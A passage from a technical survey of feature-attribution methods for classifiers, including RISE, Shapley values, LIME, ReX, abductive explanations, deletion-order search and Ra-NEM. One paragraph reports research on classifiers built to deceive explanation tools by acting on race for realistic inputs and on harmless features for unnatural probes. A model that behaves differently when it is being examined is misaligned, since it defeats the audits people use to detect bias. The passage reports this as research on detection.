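1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly until it is slightly bigger than the image.
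3. Cut out a piece of the image's size at a random position.

The enlarged masks have soft edges, so some pixels are dimmed rather than fully removed. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a pixel is nearly always kept or removed along with its neighbours, and its score mostly describes the patch around it. Even this coarse grid allows 2^49 masks, or more than 500 trillion, and 8,000 is a tiny sample of them.

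Sampling adds noise, and Petsiuk and colleagues say this is why some maps highlight parts of the background. Part of the noise comes from their formula, which adds up the outputs of all runs that kept a feature, then divides by the number of masks expected to keep it, 4,000 out of 8,000. If 4,050 masks happen to keep the feature, its score is about 1 percent too high. In the running example, A and B differ by only 0.025, a gap that would reach twice its standard error only with about 5,600 random masks. Dividing by the actual number of masks that kept each feature would reduce this to about 760.

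In tests on ResNet50 by Petsiuk and colleagues, RISE had the best insertion and deletion areas of the four methods compared, and the sliding window had the worst. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the formula, because RISE also used smaller patches and 18 times as many runs.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Here, the members are features and the earnings are the model's output. Imagine adding the features to a blank input one by one, and credit each with the rise in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Three features have six orders:

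| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.317 | 0.317 |

The credits in each row add up to 1, so the averages do too. Covert and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it is the only score that is complete and linear, gives interchangeable features equal scores, and gives a score of 0 to any feature that has no effect.

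### Why the orders differ

All these formulas use the effect of adding a feature to the features already present. They differ in how many other features are usually there. The table gives the marginal effect g(i), familiar from soft masks, when each of the other features is present with probability p:

| Chance p that another feature is present | g(A) | g(B) and g(C) |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
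| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| close to 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| average over all p from 0 to 1 | 0.367 | 0.317 |

The first row is the formula that adds one feature to an empty input, and the fourth is one-at-a-time removal. The last row is the Shapley value, which gives every p equal weight. RISE uses a single p, and its score equals

average output over all random masks + (1 − p) · g(i)

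so it ranks features by g(i). At p = 0.5 it puts A first. At any p above 0.6 it would put B and C first, with the same model and the same photograph. A keep-probability of one half is a convenient default, but nothing about the model singles it out.

The order reverses, as it does in the soft masks with an entropy term, because A adds little once B and C are usually present. In the split by Hama and colleagues, one-at-a-time removal subtracts everything A loses to overlap with B and C from A's own 0.6, which leaves 0.1. The Shapley value divides each loss equally among the features involved, which leaves A with 0.367. B and C together add an extra 0.3, and removal counts the full amount for each of them.

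In an additive model, g(i) is the same at every p, so all the formulas agree on the order.

### What the sizes of the scores mean

A Shapley value is a share of a total. In the running example, A accounts for 36.7 percent of the output under this rule for dividing joint effects, but no single deletion produces 0.367. The output falls by 0.1 without A and reaches 0.6 with A alone. A user who reads the Shapley value as a forecast of the effect of deleting A would expect a drop more than three times too large.

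A RISE score is an average output, so a feature that the model ignored would not score zero. In the running example, it would score about 0.56, the average output over all eight sets. The scores of 0.75 for A and 0.725 for B therefore look almost equal, although A's average effect is 15 percent larger than B's. Subtracting the average output over the masks that remove the feature would correct this, leaving g(i) and keeping the features in the same order.

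LIME, another widely used method, obtains its scores by fitting an additive model to the outputs on masked inputs. Covert and colleagues write its aim as choosing a constant b(0) and one number b(i) per feature to minimise

Σ weight(S) · (b(0) + Σ b(i) − v(S))² + penalty

The outer sum runs over sets S of features, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The penalty usually favours explanations with few nonzero scores. With equal weights and no penalty, the fit in the running example gives A a score of 0.375, B and C scores of 0.325 each, and a constant of 0.05. These scores equal g(i) at p = 0.5.

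The errors of such a fit also show how much the scores leave out. It predicts 0.7 for B and C together, where the model gives 0.9, and 0.425 for A alone, where the model gives 0.6. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, also fits an additive model, weighted so that its coefficients match the Shapley values. A user could report the fit's errors next to the scores to warn readers how strongly the features interact.

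### Responsibility

Another approach ignores the size of the output and considers only the decision. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, take their measure from the theory of actual causality, which studies when one event caused another. Suppose that the model in the running example answers "sheep" whenever the retained score is at least 0.65. Removing A alone does not change the answer, because B and C still score 0.9. If C is already gone, though, A and B score 0.7, and removing A then leaves 0.3 and changes the answer. A becomes decisive after one other removal. In general,

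responsibility of i = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other features that one has to remove before i becomes decisive. Removing those other features, or only some of them, must leave the answer unchanged. A feature that decides the answer on the full input has k = 0 and gets 1, and a feature that never becomes decisive gets 0. With the threshold of 0.65, k is 1 for all three features, so each gets 1/2.

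*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024; journal version June 2026) gives a newer definition based on minimal sufficient sets. A set of features is minimal sufficient if the answer stays the same when everything else is replaced, and no smaller set inside it has this property. A feature's "sufficient responsibility" is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it. At a threshold of 0.65, the minimal sufficient sets are the three pairs, so each feature again gets 1/2.

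The two definitions can give different results at other thresholds. The last column of this table gives the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain each feature, which is another possible score.

| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | 1 / (k + 1) for A, B, C | 1 / set size for A, B, C | Share of sets for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | {A}, {B, C} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
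| 0.65 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 0.8 | {B, C} | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 0.95 | {A, B, C} | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |

Under the newer definition, A ranks first at a threshold of 0.5 and last at 0.8. At 0.65, a user learns only that any two features are enough, because all three pairs pass even though {B, C} scores 0.9 and the others score 0.7. A responsibility of 1/2 reflects how many features belong to a set, not how much of the output the feature supplies.

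The tool ReX turns responsibility into a ranking of pixels. The paper by Chockler and colleagues describes the procedure as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on all combinations of covered and uncovered rectangles.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility from the combinations that keep the original class.
3. Divide the responsible rectangles again and repeat. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
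4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat everything from 20 random starting divisions and average the results.

ReX then adds pixels from the top of the ranking until the original class returns, and reports those pixels as the explanation.

The paper's definition uses the size of the set, but its printed algorithm uses 1 / (k + 1). In the paper's example, two rectangles that are needed together get 0.5 each. This fits the definition but not the algorithm, since removing either rectangle would change the class. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) also describes ReX in line with the definition, with a part that suffices alone getting 1 and each member of a smallest set of five getting 1/5.

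ReX divides a rectangle's responsibility evenly among its pixels, so the numbers on its map do not keep either meaning. A rectangle with responsibility 1/2 and 10 pixels gives each pixel 0.05, while one with responsibility 1 and 1,000 pixels gives each 0.001. This favours regions the search has narrowed down, which is sensible for finding small sets, but a pixel with twice the score of another does not necessarily have twice the responsibility.

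ReX finds small sets of pixels that restore the class. Chockler and colleagues counted how many of each tool's top-ranked pixels were needed to do this. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, ReX needed 3.3 percent of the image on average, LIME 6.5 percent, RISE 10.3 percent and KernelSHAP 66.9 percent. ReX builds its ranking from the same kind of test, so this comparison favors it. ReX also had the best insertion areas for ResNet50, but LIME did better than ReX on a vision transformer for all four collections of images (0.726 against 0.687 on ImageNet, for example).

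KernelSHAP's pixel rankings on ImageNet were probably little better than random. For ResNet50, its insertion area was 0.255 and its deletion area was 0.265, and the two areas were just as close for the other classifiers. A random order of pixels gives equal areas on average when both curves use the same replacement. Chockler and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP is a poor fit for images, but the cause may simply be that it ran at its default settings, as all the tools did, and used far too few samples for an image. The result is therefore weak evidence against Shapley values themselves.

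*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) uses ReX to compare how few pixels different classifiers need. The paper cautions that the pixel sets ReX finds are only approximately minimal, and that nearly every masked image ReX creates is unlike the photographs a classifier normally processes.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also uses "complete" explanations, which preserve the class by themselves and change it when removed from the full image. They are generally larger than sufficient sets. In the running example with a threshold of 0.5, A alone is sufficient but not complete, because B and C still pass without it. The smallest complete sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. A is in both, whereas each of the three features is in half of the minimal sufficient sets, {A} and {B, C}.

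### Counting minimal sufficient sets

Researchers who work with formal logic use a stricter notion of sufficiency. They look for sets of feature values, called abductive explanations, that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. ReX tests only one replacement, so a set that passes against a black background might fail against another. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the basic version for models whose features are all true or false, which is to write the model as a logical formula and look for a minimal set of feature values that implies the prediction.

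An input often has several abductive explanations. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, give the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant meets any of three conditions:

- an age above 20 and an educational purpose;
- a credit score above 700;
- a bank balance above 50,000.

An applicant who meets all the conditions has three explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}. Someone who sees only {age, purpose} would not learn that credit mattered. Removing features one at a time would not help either, because the loan is approved whichever one is removed, so each would score 0.

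Biradar and colleagues propose three ways to turn the full list of explanations into scores:

- the Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain a feature;
- the Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but an explanation with n features adds only 1/n;
- the responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature, as in the newer definition by Chockler and colleagues.

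The first index gives all four features of the loan model a 1. The other two give 1 to credit and balance and 1/2 to age and purpose, which reflects that credit is enough by itself while age needs a suitable purpose. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023), from a separate group, proposes scoring a feature by the share of explanations that contain it, and also proposes a version that takes the size of the explanations into account. The simple share always ranks features in the same order as the first index.

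These scores cannot both work like Shapley values and always add up to 1. Biradar and colleagues prove this for any score that meets a few modest conditions, one of which is that a feature's score stays the same if the explanations that contain it do. If {A} is the only explanation, A must score 1. If {B} then becomes an explanation too, the explanations that contain A have not changed, so A still scores 1. By the same argument, B must also score 1, and the total is 2. Dividing each score by the total would restore the sum, but A's score would then fall merely because B had become sufficient as well.

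*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies the share to finite automata, which are machines that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. The paper calls the share an unbiased measure of each feature's influence, but it is unbiased only in the sense that every explanation counts equally. Equal counting can distort the comparison when features have duplicates. Suppose the explanations are {A, B} and {D}, so A and D each appear in half of them. If the input has ten interchangeable copies of B, ten explanations contain A and only one contains D. A's share rises to 10/11 and D's falls to 1/11, although D is still enough by itself. The responsibility index stays at 1/2 for A and 1 for D. Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same evidence, so simple counts would be especially unreliable for photographs.

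The main experimental evidence for these scores comes from models built to deceive. Biradar and colleagues tested the scores on a classifier that predicts criminal risk from race alone when an input looks realistic, but switches to two harmless, artificial features when it looks unnatural. LIME and SHAP query the model on many unnatural inputs, so they mostly measure the harmless behaviour. In the attack on LIME, LIME never placed race among the top three features, while the responsibility index placed it first for 92 percent of people and the two counts did so for 84.5 percent. In the attack on SHAP, SHAP placed race first for 42 percent of people, while the three indices did so for 87 to 95 percent.

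The ranks allow ties, which makes the responsibility index look better than it is. In the attack on LIME, it also ranked each harmless feature first for 60 percent of people, so it often failed to separate race from the features meant to hide it. The two counts ranked each harmless feature first for only 16 percent. The attacks target LIME and SHAP specifically, and nobody designed one against the indices.

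### The cost in model runs

One-at-a-time removal needs one run per feature and one for the full input. Exact RISE scores and Shapley values need a run for each of the 2^d subsets of d features, as Covert and colleagues point out, so researchers estimate both from samples. For Shapley values, each sampled order of the features takes d − 1 new runs, since all orders share the blank and the full input. For an image divided into 49 patches, the 8,000 runs of RISE would cover about 166 orders. Each order gives one measurement of every patch's effect, while each random mask gives one output that counts towards the scores of all the patches the mask keeps.

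For ReX, Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of runs grows at most in proportion to

2^s · n · N

where s is the number of parts in each division, n the number of pixels and N the number of random starts. With s = 4 and N = 20 this bound is in the millions for an ordinary photograph, but the search normally discards most of the image early. On the same hardware, ReX and LIME took about 4 seconds to produce a map and RISE about 10. The saving depends on an assumption that important pixels lie inside important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues say that this can fail in principle, particularly for images altered to fool a classifier, but that they have not seen it happen in practice.

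Counting abductive explanations takes the most computation of these approaches, because one has to find them all. If any 10 of 20 features are enough for a prediction, there are 184,756 explanations. For most common types of model, finding even one is intractable in general, so researchers rely on logical solvers, which need access to the model's internal structure. To list them all, programs use the fact that every explanation contains at least one feature from each minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. In the running example with a threshold of 0.5, removing {A, B} or {A, C} changes the prediction, and the minimal sets that overlap with both are {A} and {B, C}, which are the minimal sufficient sets. Biradar and colleagues could list every explanation for tables that describe defendants and loan applicants, but a photograph has thousands of times as many features.

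## Can a search find the best order of deletion for one input?

Someone who judges rankings by their insertion or deletion area could search directly for the order with the best area, instead of scoring each feature and sorting the scores. Three features have only six possible orders, but 12 features have 479 million. An exact search needs far fewer runs of the model than that, because different orders share many of the same sets of features and the model needs to run only once on each set.

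### The best order as a path

Insertion starts with no features and adds them one at a time, so every order is a path through the subsets of the features. The insertion area is the mean score of the sets along this path. A set's score doesn't depend on the order in which its features arrived. If two paths reach the same set, we can therefore drop the one with the lower total so far, because both have the same choices ahead of them. The highest total with which any path can reach a set S is

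best(S) = v(S) + the largest value of best(S without i) over all i in S

where best is 0 for the empty set. Dynamic programming fills in these values from the smallest sets upwards. In the running example they are:

| Set | Score | Best total so far | Feature added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | A |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | B |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | C |
| A and B | 0.7 | 1.3 | B |
| A and C | 0.7 | 1.3 | C |
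| B and C | 0.9 | 1.2 | B or C |
| A, B and C | 1 | 2.3 | B or C |

Reading the last column backwards from the full set gives either A, B, C or A, C, B as the best order. The pair {B, C} has the highest score of any pair, but the best path does not include it because any path to {B, C} has to start with a score of 0.3.

For deletion, the path runs from the full set down to the empty one, and the search finds the path with the lowest total. That path removes B first, which leaves {A, C} at 0.7, then A, which leaves {C} at 0.3, for a total of 1.0. This second search needs no further runs of the model if the insertion and deletion curves use the same replacement. The method also works for the insertion area minus the deletion area, with each set T on the path scored as v(T) minus the score of the features outside T.

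In the same example, the best sets of one, two and three features score 0.6, 0.9 and 1, a total of 2.5. Using one ranking for all three sizes lowers the total to 2.3 at best. The two totals would be equal if each best set contained the smaller ones.

An exact search needs one run of the model for each of the 2^d subsets of d features. This means 4,096 runs for 12 features and about a million for 20. An image divided into 196 patches would need about 10^59 runs, so a search on images has to skip nearly all the possible orders of deletion.

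### Beam search for sentences

A beam search follows a fixed number of partial orders and abandons the rest. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use it to rank the words of a sentence:

1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend each order in the beam with every word it does not yet contain.
3. Keep the orders with the best totals so far, up to the chosen width of the beam.
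4. Repeat until the orders contain all the words, then return the best one.

A beam search with a width of 1 is a greedy search. It finds the best order for both curves in the running example, but a small change to the example can make it miss the best order. If A alone scores 0.31 instead of 0.6, greedy search still starts with A and ends with a total of 2.01. The order B, C, A has a total of 2.2, and a beam of width 2 finds it.

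Zhou and Shah tested the search on a RoBERTa model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They deleted words from the text and searched for the largest difference between the insertion and deletion areas.

| Method | Insertion area minus deletion area | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 1 | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| Beam search, width 100 | 0.720 | 4.37 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 4.75 |

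SHAP reached 0.578, removing one word at a time 0.469, and a random order 0.006. The search showed that even LIME, the best of the existing methods, scored at least 0.07 below the best possible order. Widening the beam beyond 10 barely improved the result, which suggests that the search came close to the best order but doesn't prove it.

Zhou and Shah call an exhaustive search impossible because the sentences average 19 words. Trying every order is impossible at that length, but dynamic programming would need only about 524,000 runs, one for each set of words. That is roughly 17 times as many runs as the widest beam needs, and at the same speed it would take little more than a minute. A 40-word sentence would still be impractical because it has about a trillion sets.

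The beam search could also cover more sets of deleted features at the same width if it kept only the best order for each set. As printed, the algorithm treats "A then B" and "B then A" as separate candidates, although both leave the same features and so allow the same later deletions.

The search ranks the words but doesn't show how much each one matters, which Zhou and Shah list as a limitation. They number the words by rank, then shift all the numbers by the same amount so that words counting against the prediction mostly get negative values.

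### Greedy selection of image regions

In the 2024 paper *Less is More*, Ruoyu Chen and colleagues use greedy search to rank regions of an image. They don't optimise the curves themselves. At each step they add the region that most increases the sum of four scores:

- confidence, which is high when a second network is certain about the selected regions;
- effectiveness, which adds up each region's distance to the most similar other region selected, and so rewards variety;
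- consistency, which is the similarity between the selected regions and the target, such as the features of the full image;
- collaboration, which is high when the rest of the image no longer resembles the target.

The last two correspond to the preservation and deletion games. Chen and colleagues argue that the sum is submodular and never falls when the search adds a region. If so, the older guarantee for greedy search applies, so the search reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible sum at every size.

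But the proof is weak. For three of the four scores, it assumes that regions are so small that adding one changes the score by almost nothing. Submodularity requires a region to add at least as much to a small set as to a larger one containing it, and knowing that both gains are close to zero doesn't show which is larger. In the experiments on bird photographs, each region covers 4 percent of the image, which is not especially small. The proof also assumes that every added region contributes to the explanation, which is nearly the same as assuming that the sum never falls.

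The effectiveness score can violate both conditions. Suppose two selected regions have unrelated features, at a distance of 1 from each other. Each contributes 1, for a total of 2. Adding a region with the same features as the first puts those two at distance 0, and the total falls to 1. Adding another such region leaves the total at 1. The same kind of addition therefore lowers the smaller set's score by 1 but leaves the larger set's unchanged, which violates submodularity. Even a valid guarantee would apply only to the sum of the four scores, not to the insertion or deletion area.

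The method also depends on an existing importance map. Chen and colleagues divide the image into square patches, sort them by the map, and group patches of similar importance into regions. The table shows results on bird photographs, using maps from HSIC-Attribution. HSIC-Attribution measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the output.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
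|---|---|---|
| HSIC-Attribution alone | 0.065 | 0.684 |
| Greedy search, 25 regions based on that map | 0.061 | 0.726 |
| Greedy search, 49 square patches, no map | 0.106 | 0.690 |
| Greedy search, 100 square patches, no map | 0.102 | 0.616 |
| Greedy search, 196 square patches, no map | 0.085 | 0.581 |

The search improves on both areas when it uses the map, but without the map, smaller patches make the insertion area much worse. A perfect search should lose little by going from 49 to 196 patches, since it could always add the four small patches that make up a large one as a group. So the decline must come from the greedy steps or from the difference between the four scores and the insertion area.

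An experiment on photographs of faces also suggests that greedy steps can go wrong. Chen and colleagues got an insertion area of only 0.229 when they used just the consistency score, although it is the closest of the four scores to what insertion measures. They got 0.562 with just the effectiveness score, which ignores the person's identity. Perhaps no small region resembles a whole face closely enough to guide the first few choices.

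Ranking m regions takes m(m + 1)/2 comparisons, which is 325 for 25 regions and 19,306 for 196. Each comparison needs the network's response to the selected regions and to the rest of the image, plus a run of the second network.

### Metric-Driven Attributions

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, search for an order that does well on both curves, then give each patch a magnitude. Vision transformers are image classifiers that process a picture as a grid of patches, so the patches are natural features. The search for the order has two stages:

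1. Start from a blurred image and repeatedly add the patch that gives the highest class probability. Stop when the probability reaches 90 percent of its value for the full image. These patches take the top ranks.
2. Start from a black image and repeatedly add whichever remaining patch gives the lowest probability. The patch added first takes the last rank, the next takes the rank above it, and so on.

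The second stage works backward from the end of the deletion path. Walker and colleagues chose this direction because removing one patch from a full image may change little when other patches still show the same object.

Zhou and Shah had already optimised the curves directly for text, and Macdonald and colleagues had optimised an order for a similar curve in 2021, before Walker and colleagues described their method as the first to be driven directly by the measures used to evaluate it. Møller and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no method that optimised the curves directly. A search can store a score for each set of patches, as dynamic programming does, though this would not help in practice for 196 patches. Walker and colleagues write that storing earlier results cannot shorten the search, because a patch's effect depends on the patches already present, but this only rules out storing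 one effect per patch.

To save time, the search uses an existing importance map to narrow the choice to 28 patches at each step. This reduces the number of runs from about 19,300 to roughly 5,500 for a typical image with 196 patches. The search then takes 13.3 seconds per image on the largest model tested, and 1.1 seconds on a model with 49 patches. Most of the methods it was compared with take less than half a second.

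On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the insertion area for the model with 196 patches was 0.856, while the best competitor reached 0.761. The deletion area was 0.232, which is worse than the best competitor's 0.196. A test on 100 images with different versions of the search shows how strongly the two curves conflict:

| Search optimises | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion only | 0.888 | 0.501 |
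| Deletion only | 0.710 | 0.151 |
| Both, in two stages | 0.864 | 0.259 |

The order found for insertion works very poorly for deletion. This conflict comes partly from the model, as in the running example, and partly from using blur for one curve and black for the other.

The magnitudes come from the two curves for the chosen order. Walker and colleagues turn the deletion curve upside down, average it with the insertion curve, and credit each patch with the rise in the average at that patch's step. A later patch can cause a larger rise than an earlier one, which would contradict the ranking. They therefore fit the closest curve whose rises never increase from one patch to the next, which standard quadratic programming software can do. Finally, to separate patches with equal rises, they multiply the rises by a factor that falls from almost 2 for the top patch to 1 for the last.

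In the running example, the search returns the order A, B, C. The insertion curve is 0, 0.6, 0.7, 1, and the inverted deletion curve is 0, 0.1, 0.7, 1. Their average rises by 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, so no fitting is necessary. After the final multiplication, A gets 0.58, B gets 0.47 and C gets 0.30. B and C have identical effects in every combination, but B's score is more than 50 percent higher because B happened to come before C. The sizes of the scores reflect positions along one path, so they don't reliably measure a feature's effect.

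They do improve a test called magnitude-aligned scoring, which checks whether each patch's share of the total score matches its share of the change in output along the curve. Users can also choose a "dense" map, which gives every patch above a small threshold a value based only on its rank, so the colours reflect the user's setting as well as the model's behaviour.

### Searching for one size at a time

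Other searches look for the best set of a given size, without requiring smaller sets to lie inside larger ones as they would in a ranking. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) do this for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. To test sufficiency, they look for sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words that keep the model's confidence high. To test comprehensiveness, they look for sets of the same sizes whose removal lowers its confidence the most.

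Hase and colleagues' best method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random sets of features. From each one, it repeatedly tries a slightly different set and switches to it only if the score improves. The researchers limited most methods to 1,000 passes through the model and included a random search, which draws many sets and keeps the best.

Random search did surprisingly well, beating LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only Parallel Local Search consistently beat random search, and its advantage was largest for longer texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words chosen by Parallel Local Search lowered the model's confidence by an average of 72.8 percentage points, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME.

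LIME is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it has to use one ranking for all four sizes, while the searches can choose a new set for each. Some of the searches' advantage may come from not having to include each smaller set in the larger ones.

### Exploiting quirks of the model

A search tries thousands of partly deleted inputs and keeps those with the most extreme outputs. Some of these outputs may be accidental, especially if the model never saw such inputs during training. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on single words. If an experimenter replaces the word with a special mask token that was absent from the training data, the output may reflect the classifier's random starting weights more than anything it learned.

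They therefore trained a second group of models on both complete and masked texts. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models handled missing words much better. High scores also became harder to find. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the sets found by random search made the ordinary models 1.5 points more confident than the full text did, but made the models trained on masked texts 15.4 points less confident. On BoolQ, the drop in confidence from removing the chosen words shrank from 55.8 to 31.6 points.

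Hase and colleagues conclude that both measures are easier to optimise when masked inputs are unfamiliar, because more sets push the model to extreme confidence. Another possible explanation for the BoolQ result is that a model trained with most of the words missing should depend less on any particular few. The SNLI result is harder to explain this way, since that training should have helped the model stay confident with few words. An ordinary model's high confidence about how two sentences relate is also suspicious when it is given at most half their words. However, training on masked texts produces a different model, so it cannot fix the explanation of a model already in use.

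An optimiser with more freedom than a search over deletion orders can fool a classifier almost every time. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tested colour attributions optimised without constraints on six image classifiers. They could make the classifier report the target class from an entirely black image in 93 to 100 percent of cases. One of the constraints tested reduced this to at most 0.1 percent. A search over orders of patches can't create new patterns, because it only decides which original patches are visible, but it can still find a combination whose outline happens to trigger the class.

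Zhou and Shah looked for signs of such exploitation in their beam search. If a good score depended on a few accidental combinations of words, small changes to the order should ruin it. They tested this by adding random noise to the ranks. The search results got worse slightly faster than those of other methods, but still had the best comprehensiveness when many words had changed places.

Zhou and Shah also trained models on reviews with random labels and added text that revealed the label, so they knew which words an accurate model had to use. When the added text was a single word, the search, LIME and one-at-a-time removal all ranked it first. When it was a whole sentence, added only to positive reviews, the search placed 92 percent of its words among the top ranks, compared with 84 percent for LIME. When both positive and negative reviews had an added sentence, the search placed 67 percent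 there and LIME 72 percent. Zhou and Shah explain that deleting words from a review does not give it the sentence that marks the opposite label, so the deletion scores may not show how much the model relies on the original sentence. The search's lower result therefore need not mean that it exploited the model.

The risk is harder to rule out when researchers search for evidence of a class that the model did not predict. Chen and colleagues took 400 bird photographs that a classifier had labelled wrongly and searched for regions that made it favour the correct species. With 100 patches, the classifier's highest confidence in the correct species along the path averaged 0.52, compared with 0.25 for HSIC-Attribution. They interpret the regions left out as the cause of the error. But a search with this many choices might also raise the confidence for a species that isn't in the picture. Running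 the search for a few unrelated species would show how much of the 0.52 comes from evidence for the correct one.

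## How can a network learn to rank features from binary masks of random size?

A search for the best pixel order starts from scratch for every image and can take thousands of model runs. A trained explainer is a second network that learns from many images how to rank pixels, so it can rank those of a new image in one pass. Møller and colleagues built such a network in 2026 and called it Ranking-NEM, or Ra-NEM. Like NEM-U, it attaches a decoder to the frozen target model, but it uses the decoder's output only to rank the pixels.

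The training goal is the insertion area, which is the mean of v(T(k)) over all values of k. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values of k, too many to try at every training step. But if we draw k at random, with every value equally likely, v(T(k)) equals the insertion area on average. Training the network to do well for a random k therefore trains it to do well on the insertion area.

### One training step

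For each training image, Ra-NEM goes through five steps:

1. The explainer gives every pixel a score.
2. The program draws a random k and adds random noise to the scores.
3. It keeps the k pixels with the highest noisy scores and replaces the others with zeros, a blurred copy of the image, or noise.
4. The target model classifies the result. The reward is the probability of the class that it predicted for the full image.
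5. The optimiser adjusts the explainer's weights to increase the reward.

The training images need no labels because the target model's own prediction sets the class. The objective also has no penalty for large masks, so users don't have to decide how much output to give up for a smaller mask, which the earlier NEM methods required.

### Gumbel noise

The noise in step 2 follows the Gumbel distribution. To draw a value from it, take a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln U). The reason for this choice is a connection with random draws. We can turn the scores a(i) into probabilities:

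p(i) = exp(a(i)) / (sum of exp(a(j)) over all features j)

We can draw features one at a time with these probabilities, removing each one we draw and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Adding Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting them produces each order with the same probability as this procedure. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) proves this result and calls it the Gumbel top-k trick.

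For example, if A has a score of 1 and B and C have 0.5 each, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27. The chance of getting B first and A second is 0.27 · 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.27), or about 0.17. Kool and colleagues point out that p(i) is the chance that feature i comes first, and that the feature's chance of being among the top k isn't proportional to p(i). If k = 3, all three features are certain to be included.

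L2X selects features by repeating a random draw k times, so it needs more computation as k grows. Ra-NEM can keep 30,000 pixels as easily as 10 because, with Gumbel noise, one set of noisy scores is enough for any k, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains.

The noise also lets the explainer try out different orders. The chance that feature i lands above feature j is

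1 / (1 + exp(a(j) − a(i)))

which is 50 percent for equal scores, 73 percent if i leads by 1, and 95 percent if it leads by 3. Early in training, when the scores are close together, the order changes a lot from one draw to the next. The explainer can make an order more reliable by moving the scores apart.

### A gradient for a binary choice

The optimiser updates the scores based on how the reward changes with them. But a tiny change in a score usually leaves the same pixels in the top k, so the reward stays the same and its slope is 0. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) therefore describes the Gumbel top-k trick as non-differentiable.

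Ra-NEM gets around this with a straight-through gradient, which runs the model with the binary mask but calculates the gradient as if a smooth function had produced the mask. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, introduced the name and presented the method as a heuristic. The published code for Ra-NEM works as follows:

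1. Subtract one number from all the scores, so that they become the logarithms of the probabilities p(i).
2. Add Gumbel noise to each score.
3. Sort the noisy scores from highest to lowest.
4. Subtract the score in place k + 1 from all of them, and pass each result z through a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The top k features get values above 0.5, and the feature in place k + 1 gets exactly 0.5.
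5. Set the mask to 1 for the top k features and to 0 for the rest, but keep the slope of the sigmoid for the gradient.
6. Put the mask values back in their original positions, and fill the removed positions with the replacement.

The slope of the sigmoid is s · (1 − s), which is largest near the cut-off. The optimiser therefore mainly adjusts features that only just made it into the mask or only just missed it.

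The subtraction in the first line has no effect on the result, because it shifts every score by the same number, which cancels out when the fourth line takes the difference between noisy scores. Møller and colleagues include it for numerical stability and say that it makes the scores depend on each other, which should prevent them from diverging. Any dependence between the scores comes from the subtraction in the fourth line.

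The following table shows one training step for the running example with k = 1. It assumes that the output changes linearly as a single mask value goes from 0 to 1. Real networks do not behave this way in general.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gumbel noise | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| Noisy score | 0.81 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| Sigmoid value | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Binary mask | 0 | 1 | 0 |
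| Effect of the feature when B is kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
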